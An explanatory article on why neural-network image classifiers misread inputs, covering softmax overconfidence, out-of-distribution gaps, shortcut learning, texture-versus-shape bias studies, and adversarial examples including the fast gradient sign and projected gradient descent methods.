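# Why neural networks miss the meaning of their inputs, and how inputs between and beyond their training categories fool them

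## What a classifier learns and where its training leaves gaps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the outputs people want. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Most classifiers are now neural networks. They are often very accurate on data that resemble their training examples, but on other data they can be wrong with high confidence, even on pictures that anyone would find easy. Most explanations of these errors start from what a classifier computes and how training shapes it.

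### From a picture to a probability

A classifier works only on numbers. A digital colour picture has three per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, becomes a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network turns that list into one score per category through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum. It then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Training changes the weights and constants, which are called parameters, but not the network's layout.

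The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of all the results. Suppose a network with the categories cat, dog and rabbit outputs the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a photograph. The powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, and their total is 11.212. Dividing each by the total gives 0.659 for cat, 0.242 for dog and 0.099 for rabbit. The classifier answers cat with a confidence of 0.659, where confidence means the probability it gives to its chosen category.

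The three probabilities sum to 1 whatever the scores are, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting the same constant from every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, a fact that Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses to avoid numerical overflow. So scores of −98, −99 and −99.9 also give probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. If we read a score as the amount of evidence for a category, a picture with almost no evidence for any of the three animals can get the same confidence as a picture with plenty.

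A classifier's confidence can also differ from how often it is right. Ideally, answers given with a confidence of 0.659 would be right about 66 times in 100. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured how far image classifiers depart from this ideal on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories. Earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence, but three newer networks were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2 per cent of the pictures, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average, mainly because it was too low. On corrupted or unusually hard pictures, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new networks. All those pictures still showed one of the thousand categories, so the study did not measure confidence on inputs that have no right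 answer on the list.

### What training rewards

Training needs examples with labels, typically supplied by people, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct category. If the photograph above shows a cat, its loss is −ln 0.659, or about 0.42, but if it shows a rabbit, the loss is about 2.3. The total loss is the sum over all the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Hanada points out that a label could in principle record doubt, such as half dog and half fox, but the usual label assigns 1 to a single category and 0 to the rest.

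The loss is a sum over training examples, so an input that isn't among them contributes no term to it. The network still produces an output for such an input, but that output is a by-product of whatever parameters happened to fit the examples.

Networks that fit the same training examples can disagree on other inputs. Hanada trains a very small network, which takes two numbers as input, on only four examples. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for dogs, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for cats. Many settings of the parameters fit all four. One setting computes the difference between the two numbers, ignores the sign, and outputs cat if the result exceeds one half. Another adds the two numbers, subtracts the sum from 2 if it is greater than 1, and outputs cat if the result exceeds one half. With a last layer that multiplies the distance from the threshold by 20, both settings classify all four examples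 correctly, with the same loss of nearly zero. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs dog and the second cat, each with a confidence above 99.99 per cent. Far away, at (10, 3), the first outputs cat and the second dog, with even higher confidence. Nothing in the four examples favours either setting. Which one a training run reaches depends on its random starting values and on the details of the procedure.

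Real training sets are much larger, but so is the space of possible inputs. Each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture usually takes one of 256 values, so the count of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. The thousand-category ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures. Most possible pictures are coloured noise that no camera will ever record, so the comparison exaggerates the practical problem, but it gives a fair idea of how little of the function the examples determine.

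### The training distribution and its holes

Training pictures come from particular websites, cameras or hospitals. Researchers usually model such a source as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, called the training distribution, and treat each example as an independent draw from it. A network could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back as a test set. High accuracy on the test set is good evidence that the network can handle new pictures from the same source, but weak evidence about anything else, because the test set has the same gaps as the training examples.

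*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes these gaps for a classifier of cats and dogs. Its training set contains only certain breeds, poses, backgrounds and lighting. A missing breed leaves a gap inside the training distribution. Foxes, ducks and houses lie outside the distribution, as do drawings of dogs if all the training pictures were photographs. Inputs of a kind that was absent or rare in training are called out-of-distribution.

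The classifier cannot give a correct answer for the duck or the house. Training a model on only cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other categories exist, which Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption. Softmax enforces this by making the probabilities of cat and dog sum to 1, even for a house. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that there is no output for "none of the above". A developer can add one, but then has to find training examples for it among an endless variety of things that are neither cats nor dogs.

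### Boundaries and distances

A classifier assigns a category to every possible input, so it divides the whole space of inputs into regions, one for each category. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, calls the attempt to do this from finitely many examples "unwise and improper". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the model switches from one category to another. In the example with three animals, a change to the photograph that raised the dog score from 1.0 to 2.0 and left the other scores the same would put it exactly on the boundary between cat and dog, with a probability of 0.465 for each. Training examples constrain the boundary where there are many of them, but it also runs through regions where there are too few to constrain it much.

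How close an input lies to the boundary depends on how one measures a change to a picture. Three measures are common, all computed from the list of numbers, with each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- The largest change to any pixel, or more exactly to any single colour value. A limit of 3/255 on this measure allows every value to move by at most three of its 255 steps.
- The Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Moving all 150,528 values by 3/255 gives a length of about 4.6.
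- The number of pixels changed, however much each of them changes.

None of these measures of the size of a change captures what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original photograph. The noise typically changed each value by about a twentieth of the full range, which produced visible grain but left the bird recognizable. The two changes are equal in Euclidean length. The noise is the larger change by number of pixels, since it affects the whole picture, while the pineapple is almost certainly larger by the biggest change to any one pixel.

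Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always places pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The simple measures remain in use because they are easy to compute and make results comparable. They also work for very small changes, since moving each colour value by no more than a step or two doesn't change what anyone thinks the picture shows.

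### A standard for getting the meaning right

Judging a classifier's answer wrong requires a standard independent of the classifier. The usual standard is a competent labeller, an idealised person who gives every input its right category or says that it has none. Tramèr and colleagues formally define this labeller as a function with one more possible output than the classifier, a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. They also observe that people can label far more than any data set contains, since data sets are cleaned and standardised selections of what exists. In experiments, a panel of people stands in for the ideal labeller. Tramèr and colleagues counted a picture as having changed category when more than 70 per cent of their panel agreed on a new one.

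Sometimes the right answer is to divide probability between categories. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) define an input as truly ambiguous if more than one category has a probability above zero given everything the input shows. This ambiguity comes from the problem itself, so it would remain even for the best expert. They distinguish it from closeness to a decision boundary, which depends on the model. A badly trained model's boundary may run through pictures of obvious cats.

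Their medical example shows why the labeller needs all these answers. A system looks for a type of cancer in ultrasound images. One patient has an implant, which was rare in training, and the network may mistake it for a sign of disease, while a doctor would simply label the image. Another image contains too little information to tell whether the patient has cancer, so the answer should be a probability, which the patient can use to decide on further tests. A third file is not an ultrasound image, and the system should refuse to answer.

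As a working definition, a model can be said to have learned the meaning of a set of categories if, starting from an input it classifies correctly, its answer changes when a competent labeller's answer does and otherwise stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew a matching distinction between "semantic" changes to an input, which alter the labeller's answer, and "nuisance" changes, which do not. Language researchers have built similar tests. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts made small edits to test examples that changed the right label, to see whether a model's answer changed too.

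This is a test of behaviour, and some philosophers hold that understanding requires more. It is still demanding, because it covers every input that anyone could present, whereas test-set accuracy covers only the training distribution. An ordinary classifier cannot pass it completely, because it cannot answer "no category" when the labeller does. Researchers can measure how and how often a model fails it.

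### Four ways to fail

A network can correctly classify a photograph of a cat on a sofa, then label it a dog after someone alters every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. It works because the network is too sensitive to changes that don't affect a picture's meaning, a weakness that researchers reported in 2013.

Now suppose someone replaces the cat with a dog of about the same size, leaves the sofa and the light as they were, and the network still answers "cat". Jacobsen and colleagues called such an input an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network's output does not vary when it should. They also pointed out that the same picture can illustrate either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on which picture was changed to make it. If people see a dog and the network answers "cat", the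 error is excessive sensitivity when the original was a dog that the network classified correctly, and excessive invariance when the original was a cat. Limiting the size of the change usually separates the two errors, because a change too small to see cannot turn a cat into a dog.

In another photograph, the animal sits at the far end of a garden at dusk, and its outline could be a cat's or a small dog's. The competent labeller gives each about even odds. A network that outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.98 has failed to distinguish this ambiguous input from a clear one, and the failure is just as bad if the animal turns out to be a cat.

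Finally, the picture may contain nothing but coloured static. The labeller would say it belongs to no category, but the network must choose one and can output "dog" with near certainty. In 2014, researchers deliberately produced such pictures and called them fooling images.

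## Why training favours predictive cues over the concept itself

A photograph of a cow usually also shows its surroundings, such as grass, a fence or a hill. Any of these can help to predict the label "cow", and nothing in the loss separates the animal from them. A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect and use. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the concept, as with grass and cows, and they call reliance on such features shortcut learning.

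### Cows, camels and the ground under them

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and the rest on sand, while 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand and the rest on grass. A model that uses only the background labels every picture with grass "cow" and every picture with sand "camel". It gets 1,900 of the 2,000 training pictures right, and about 95 per cent of a test set from the same source. But it mislabels every cow on sand, so it would get every picture of cows on a beach wrong.

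Suppose a second model ignores the background and identifies the animal by its shape, getting one picture in twenty wrong on any background. It also scores 95 per cent on the test, and it would keep that score on the beach. A developer who sees only the two test scores has no reason to prefer either model. Sorting the test pictures by background would reveal the difference, but only if someone thought of the background and the test set contained some cows on sand. If every cow in the source stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background model would score 100 per cent and look like the better one.

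Training can easily end up with something close to the background model because the background is an easy feature that removes most of the loss. At the start, the network gives each animal a probability of about 0.5, and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. Using only the background, the best it can do is to give 0.95 to the animal that usually appears with that background. This lowers the average loss to −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.199, a reduction of more than 70 per cent.

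Relying on the background also weakens the push towards learning anything else. With cross-entropy and two categories, each picture pushes the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong category. This is 0.5 for every picture at the start. Once the model uses the background, it is 0.05 for 95 per cent of the pictures and 0.95 for the 100 pictures with the unusual background, which make up the other 5 per cent. The average is 0.095. A feature that tracked the animal's form perfectly would now get about a fifth of its original push, half of it from those 100 pictures. Further training could still pick up the animal's form from them, but a large network can lower the loss just as well by memorising each one from a detail such as an odd cloud or a fence post.

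### Simplicity bias

When two features predict the label equally well, gradient descent tends to rely on the simpler one. This tendency, called simplicity bias, appears even in a model small enough to analyse by hand.

Suppose the model adds up two features, one for the ground and one for the animal's form, each multiplied by a weight, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. In training, both features are always positive for cows and negative for camels, so either would be enough. The ground feature has a size of 3 because the ground fills most of the picture, while the form feature has a size of 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so if both weights start at zero, the ground's weight is always three times the form's. The ground therefore contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much to the sum.

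When training has raised the confidence to 0.99, the sum for a cow on grass is ln 99, or about 4.6, of which the ground contributes 4.14 and the form 0.46. For a cow on sand, the ground's contribution becomes negative, so the sum is 0.46 − 4.14 = −3.68. The model classifies the cow as a camel with a confidence of 0.975, even though the animal's form matched the correct label in every training example.

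The imbalance is probably larger in real networks, which have many layers. A single weighted sum can measure how green a picture is, but detecting a cow's outline takes several layers working together, and those layers improve only while there is still loss to reduce. "Simple" here refers to what the network must compute. Most people would find it far easier to spot the cow than to estimate the photograph's average greenness.

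### Negative images

*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of whether image classifiers had learned the structure of objects or something more superficial. It trained convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives, in which every value x between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − x. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Taking the negative is a very large change by the usual distance measures, but it leaves every edge in place. Ten people also sorted a sample of the traffic-sign pictures, without knowing that it included negatives.

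| Pictures | Who classified them | Right on ordinary pictures | Right on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Handwritten digits | Network trained with shifted and mirrored copies as well | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Small colour photographs, ten categories | Deepest of five networks | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Colour traffic signs, 43 categories | Network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
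| Colour traffic signs, 43 categories | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |

The digits are the clearest case of simplicity bias, because edges alone are enough to tell one digit from another. A negative image keeps those edges, yet the network misread about two thirds of the negative digits. Training with shifted and mirrored copies, a standard way to make a network more robust, barely changed accuracy on ordinary digits but lowered accuracy on negatives almost to chance.

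The network for colour photographs did better on negatives, although it was the weakest on ordinary pictures. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its training data. Birds come in many colours, so colour is a poor predictor of "bird", and the network had to use other features. Pictures of the same traffic sign are much alike, so colour predicts the category well. Colour is a deliberate part of a traffic sign's design, which makes it less obviously a shortcut than brightness is for a digit. But people's answers hardly changed when the colours did, so by the standard of the competent labeller the network's answers should not have changed either.

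These were small networks from 2017 that worked on tiny images, so the percentages are little evidence about current networks. The method is still useful, because changing images in ways that leave them easy for people to recognise can reveal errors that don't show up in the ordinary test score. Training on negatives raised accuracy on negatives but didn't fix the errors on other transformations.

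### Texture against shape

Most later experiments studied texture, the pattern of an object's surface, rather than brightness. Texture is a likely shortcut because a filter that covers a few pixels can detect fur or scales, whereas detecting an outline requires comparing distant parts of the picture.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a widely used convolutional network. The network ranked the label that matched the shape first for only 5 of the 40, and 209th on average among its possible answers. Shape affected its answers more for artefacts and rigid objects than for animals. In another experiment, disrupting the overall shape of objects while preserving their local features reduced people's accuracy to 28 per cent, but the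 networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the contour made the networks fail but caused people no difficulty. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks can use short stretches of edge but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette with an elephant's skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people labelled hundreds of these pictures by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to label them by texture. These cue-conflict tests became a standard way to compare networks with people.

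Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) controlled the two cues more carefully in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They started with 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants, butterflies, mugs and telephones. They rendered each object from twelve angles with each of 100 textures, which gave 120,000 combinations. They made two versions of each combination: a shaded one, which included the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and a flat one, which showed only the outline and texture. Five networks and 125 students classified the images.

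On the flat pictures, the networks named the shape in 35 per cent of cases and the texture in 27 per cent. The students were right 87 per cent of the time when asked for the shape and 56 per cent when asked for the texture. They knew in each block of trials which of the two to name, whereas a network gave one answer per picture, which could match the shape, the texture or neither. So the gap between 35 and 87 per cent partly reflects the instructions. Cutler and colleagues reply that the networks would have reached only about 61 per cent even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer. This is a fair argument that the gap is real, but it doesn't show how wide the gap would be if a network could receive the same instruction.

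In the experiment, four of the five networks followed shape more often than texture even without shading. With shading, all five did, and accuracy by shape rose to about 46 per cent. Earlier cue-conflict pictures often left out shading along with the original surface, so some of the apparent bias towards texture may have been due to missing information about shape.

People and networks seem to use that shading differently. When people saw an object from a typical angle, shading made no significant difference to their accuracy, which was about 95 per cent with or without it. From unusual angles, it raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. Shading helped the networks more at typical angles (12 percentage points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while the networks treat it as another surface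 pattern, which helps most when it resembles the training photographs.

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 compared people with far more networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested more than 200, with varied designs and training, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. In a further set, many small copies of objects filled the frame, which preserved the inner details but not the usual outline. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The silhouettes avoid the main weakness of the cue-conflict pictures because they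 contain no rival texture that could count as an alternative answer.

### Data or architecture

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents a gap found in more than 200 networks as a structural fault of neural networks in general, which neither more data nor larger models will cure. A survey of existing networks cannot establish that, since it does not cover networks that nobody has yet built or trained. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, makes a narrower claim, limited to convolutional networks that pass information in one direction, from input to output. Kayyam holds that their bias towards texture stems from their design, and that only architectures which integrate information across the whole picture will remove it.

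Architecture mattered in at least one experiment that held the training data constant. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, tested networks on objects made only of points scattered over a surface. With 20 per cent of the points kept, people recognised 86.4 per cent of the objects and a convolutional network recognised 48.6 per cent. A transformer, a type of network that weighs the relations between parts of its input, reached 87.1 per cent. Fu and colleagues traced most of the advantage to a step that repeatedly merges neighbouring points into a coarser summary. However, the transformer also had about five times as many parameters, and the objects had no texture that the networks could have used instead of shape.

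Other results suggest that the training data matters. Of the five networks that Cutler and colleagues compared, the least biased towards texture was ViT, a transformer that can relate any two patches of a picture. The most biased was Swin, a transformer that relates patches only within limited windows. This difference fits Kayyam's emphasis on global integration, but it could also come from the data, because ViT had trained on about 300 times as many pictures. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes convolutional networks without feedback connections that trained on the kinds of contour people recognise most easily. These networks could then handle a wide range of curvatures, much as people do, and training on other curvatures did not give the same flexibility. Following a contour is a much narrower task than recognising an object, but the result makes it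 harder to attribute networks' failures to architecture alone.

Training on captioned pictures has also raised the share of answers that follow shape in cue-conflict tests. But networks can probably learn only a limited amount about geometry from captions. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the researcher Katherine Storrs says that training data contain many named objects but fewer captions that describe the exact size, shape and position of lines.

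Cutler and colleagues found direct evidence that a network can extract information about shape yet make little use of it. They took ViT, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to classify their shaded pictures by shape. The last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute. Accuracy by shape rose from 62 per cent to 97.7 per cent on shaded pictures, and the retrained network reached 83.4 per cent on flat ones. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the same 100 objects appeared in both training and testing. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the network had no access to shape. Its original training had done little to favour shape over texture when the two conflicted.

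### A disputed score

Researchers often summarise a cue-conflict test with a shape-bias score. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, by Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, describes this score as the number of correct answers by shape divided by the number correct by either shape or texture. The average figures for flat pictures above give a score of 35 / (35 + 27), or about 56 per cent.

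The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network whose answers matched the shape in 3.5 per cent of cases and the texture in 2.7 per cent would get the same 56 per cent, although it recognised almost nothing. A network's score can also rise because it gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape. A high score therefore shows that a network favours shape when its answer matches one of the cues, but not how well it recognises either.

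The score also depends on how researchers make the pictures. Cutler and colleagues point out that the picture of a cat with elephant skin still shows traces of the cat's eyes and face, so some of the evidence for "cat" comes from features other than its outline. Training on pictures in painted styles, which makes texture less useful as a cue, increases shape bias on some tests. It made little difference on the flat pictures of Cutler and colleagues, where 44 per cent of correct answers followed texture for a network with ordinary training and 42 per cent did for the same network with painted pictures added. Kayyam also attributes much of the disagreement in this literature to method.

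Evidence that networks respond to shape predates the claim that they ignore it. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to fine variations in shape and could account for many human judgements of it. This is compatible with the later results on texture, because a network can be sensitive to shape without basing its decisions on it.

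### Outlines that are enough by themselves

If a network could use only texture, no plain outline should be able to produce a confident answer. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, showed that suitable outlines can. They described a closed curve as a sum of simple rotations,

z(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), for k from −K to K,

where t runs once around the curve and each coefficient cₖ sets the size and starting angle of one rotation. A larger K allows finer detail. With K = 25, only 51 coefficients define the whole outline. A program drew the curve as a filled shape on a black background and passed it to a classifier. Gradient descent then adjusted the coefficients, while the classifier stayed fixed, until the confidence in a chosen category was as high as possible.

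For the category "ice bear", confidence rose from 1.14 per cent at K = 5 to 98.86 per cent at K = 25. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on seven networks. With more than 20 terms, the outline produced the intended answer in over 96 per cent of cases on most networks, and in about 90 per cent on Swin. The outline for "tench", a freshwater fish, looks like a fish to people as well. The outline for "golden retriever" is more abstract, but the network still gave it 81.52 per cent confidence.

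So these networks have learned links between contours and categories, and they don't need texture to give a confident answer. This doesn't show that they recognise shapes the way people do. An optimiser searched for whatever contour worked best on each network, and responding to such a contour is a much weaker achievement than recognising the silhouette of a real bear. An abstract outline may score highly because of a few distinctive pieces of edge, which would fit the finding of Baker and colleagues that local contours matter more to networks than the whole shape.

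A related experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They used the same kind of curve to mask parts of photographs and searched for the smallest region whose removal changed the network's answer. Covering the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, about 26 per cent of the picture, made the network answer "hammerhead" with high confidence. Covering the face of a boxer, 11.49 per cent of the picture, changed the answer to "basenji", another breed of dog. The shark is the stronger evidence, because a person might also be unsure of the dog's breed without seeing its face. The shark's body was still visible, and a hammerhead looks different mainly at the head.

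### Shape and concepts

Shape is a more reliable cue to most objects than background is, but it can also mislead. A garden ornament can have the exact outline of a cow, and a real cow lying facing away from the camera has an unusual outline. A network that used shape exactly as people do could therefore still give the wrong answer when an object is shaped like something else or has an unusual shape for its category.

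Texture is not always a shortcut, since wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant in a way that grass is not part of a cow. Cutler and colleagues note that people also rely more on texture when they distinguish similar subcategories or read medical images, and that ImageNet requires networks to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Training that rewards such distinctions favours the use of fur as a cue. Some of the patterns a network learns may be useful but fragile, and shortcuts in medical imaging can be harder to spot than grass under a cow.

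Some pictures in these experiments also test meaning better than others. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin shows neither animal. People choose "cat" when they have to choose, but a competent labeller could reasonably say that the picture has no category, so the answer "elephant" is more evidence of a different strategy than of a mistake. A negative of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and a clear silhouette of a cat still shows a cat, so errors on those pictures count as failures to track the category.

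A network that fails in these ways may still contain something like a concept. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the way 162 vision models represent similarities between objects into a small set of dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across models were easier to interpret than those found in only one, and they depended more on conceptual properties of the pictures. A network may contain a dimension that does not determine its answer, as the retraining of ViT suggests for shape. The experiments on negatives and silhouettes measure answers, and a wrong answer may come from poor use of information that the network has.

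Some categories have no reliable visual cue to learn, even for a system that handles shape well. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses monkeys that learned to apply many visual distinctions to new pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed on distinctions that human culture defines. The monkeys behaved more like networks trained on images alone than like people. Both may fail on such categories because they lack experience of how people use the things in the pictures.

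## Small changes that flip the answer

People notice at once that a negative image, or a cat with an elephant's skin, looks odd. An adversarial example usually looks like an ordinary photograph, and people can identify it only from the classifier's answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples and described a way to find them.

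### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Suppose a network labels a picture x correctly. Szegedy and colleagues chose a different label l and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

where ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change and f is the network's answer. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l, and adjusted the weighting to get the smallest change that still worked. Unlike training, this search adjusts the picture and leaves the parameters fixed.

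"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports small changes that flipped the answer for every picture and every network tested. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading convolutional network of the time, labelled a random selection of quite different pictures "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value.

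The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so random changes do far less damage than tailored ones. On handwritten digits, a tailored change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable for people, but the network's accuracy was still 51 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but some rational numbers are as close to it as one likes. This would explain why test sets miss adversarial examples while a search finds them everywhere. Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that it doesn't explain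 why training should produce such a strange rule.

### Many small pushes that add up

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler cause, now known as the linear explanation. Take a model that computes a score as a weighted sum of its n inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Now change each input xᵢ by an amount ηᵢ no larger than ε. The score changes by w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. This is largest when every ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, so that no two terms cancel:

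w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

For a picture with 150,528 colour values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, an aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned change moves the score about 388 times as far, although both change every colour value by 1/255.

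If the score is the "dog" score minus the "cat" score, a change of 5.9 can take a model from 95 per cent confidence in "cat" to 95 per cent confidence in "dog".

Deep networks consist largely of weighted sums, with non-linear functions between the layers. If those functions only replace negative values with zero, the network is piecewise linear, which means that around almost any picture there is a region, possibly small, where each score is exactly a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights in that sum are the gradient of the score with respect to the picture, which a computer can calculate about as easily as the gradients used in training.

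### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method applies this idea directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises with each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) note in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* that the method works well on piecewise linear networks because it is linear too. But when they trained networks far beyond the point of lowest test loss, the gradient at some inputs became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which left the method with no direction to follow. So even when the one-step method fails on a picture, there may still be an adversarial example close by.

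The iterated form, usually called projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. Allowed values lie within ε of the original and between 0 and 1, and the projection Π moves any value outside this range to the nearest allowed one. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a colour value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. The method recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow curves in the network's function that a single step ignores.

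One gradient step on the input can flip the answer of many untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* for convolutional networks with random weights and two categories, where the sign of a single score decides the answer. With a probability of at least 0.95, the step flips the sign, and its length does not grow with the number of input values. The length of a typical picture, treated as a vector, grows with the square root of that number, so the change becomes smaller relative to the picture as pictures get larger.

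The outline of their proof closely follows the linear explanation. With high probability, the score is within some constant a of zero, its slope is at least C, and the slope varies by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so it stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Moving the input the full distance in the direction that pushes the score toward zero therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. The score crosses zero because it started at most a away.

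The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth non-linear functions, and layers that don't widen much from one to the next. It also applies to random networks, whose answers are meaningless, so we can't use it to predict how fragile a trained network will be. But it shows that this kind of sensitivity can arise without shortcuts in the training data.

### Why one change fools several networks

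Changes made to fool one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, made for the first network, gave the second an error rate of only 5.9 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise. A network of a different size, trained on the same half as the first, misread 98 per cent of the enlarged examples.

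The linear explanation accounts for this easily. If two networks learn similar weights because they learn the same task, a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the other's. It is much harder to explain why separately trained networks should have their pockets in the same places.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared pairs of networks trained from different random starting values. In superposition, features overlap because a network packs them into too little space. When correlations across all the features in the data led both networks to arrange them alike, 98 per cent of the changes that fooled one network also fooled the other. The rate was 33 per cent when features were correlated only within pairs, and 5 per cent when there were no correlations.

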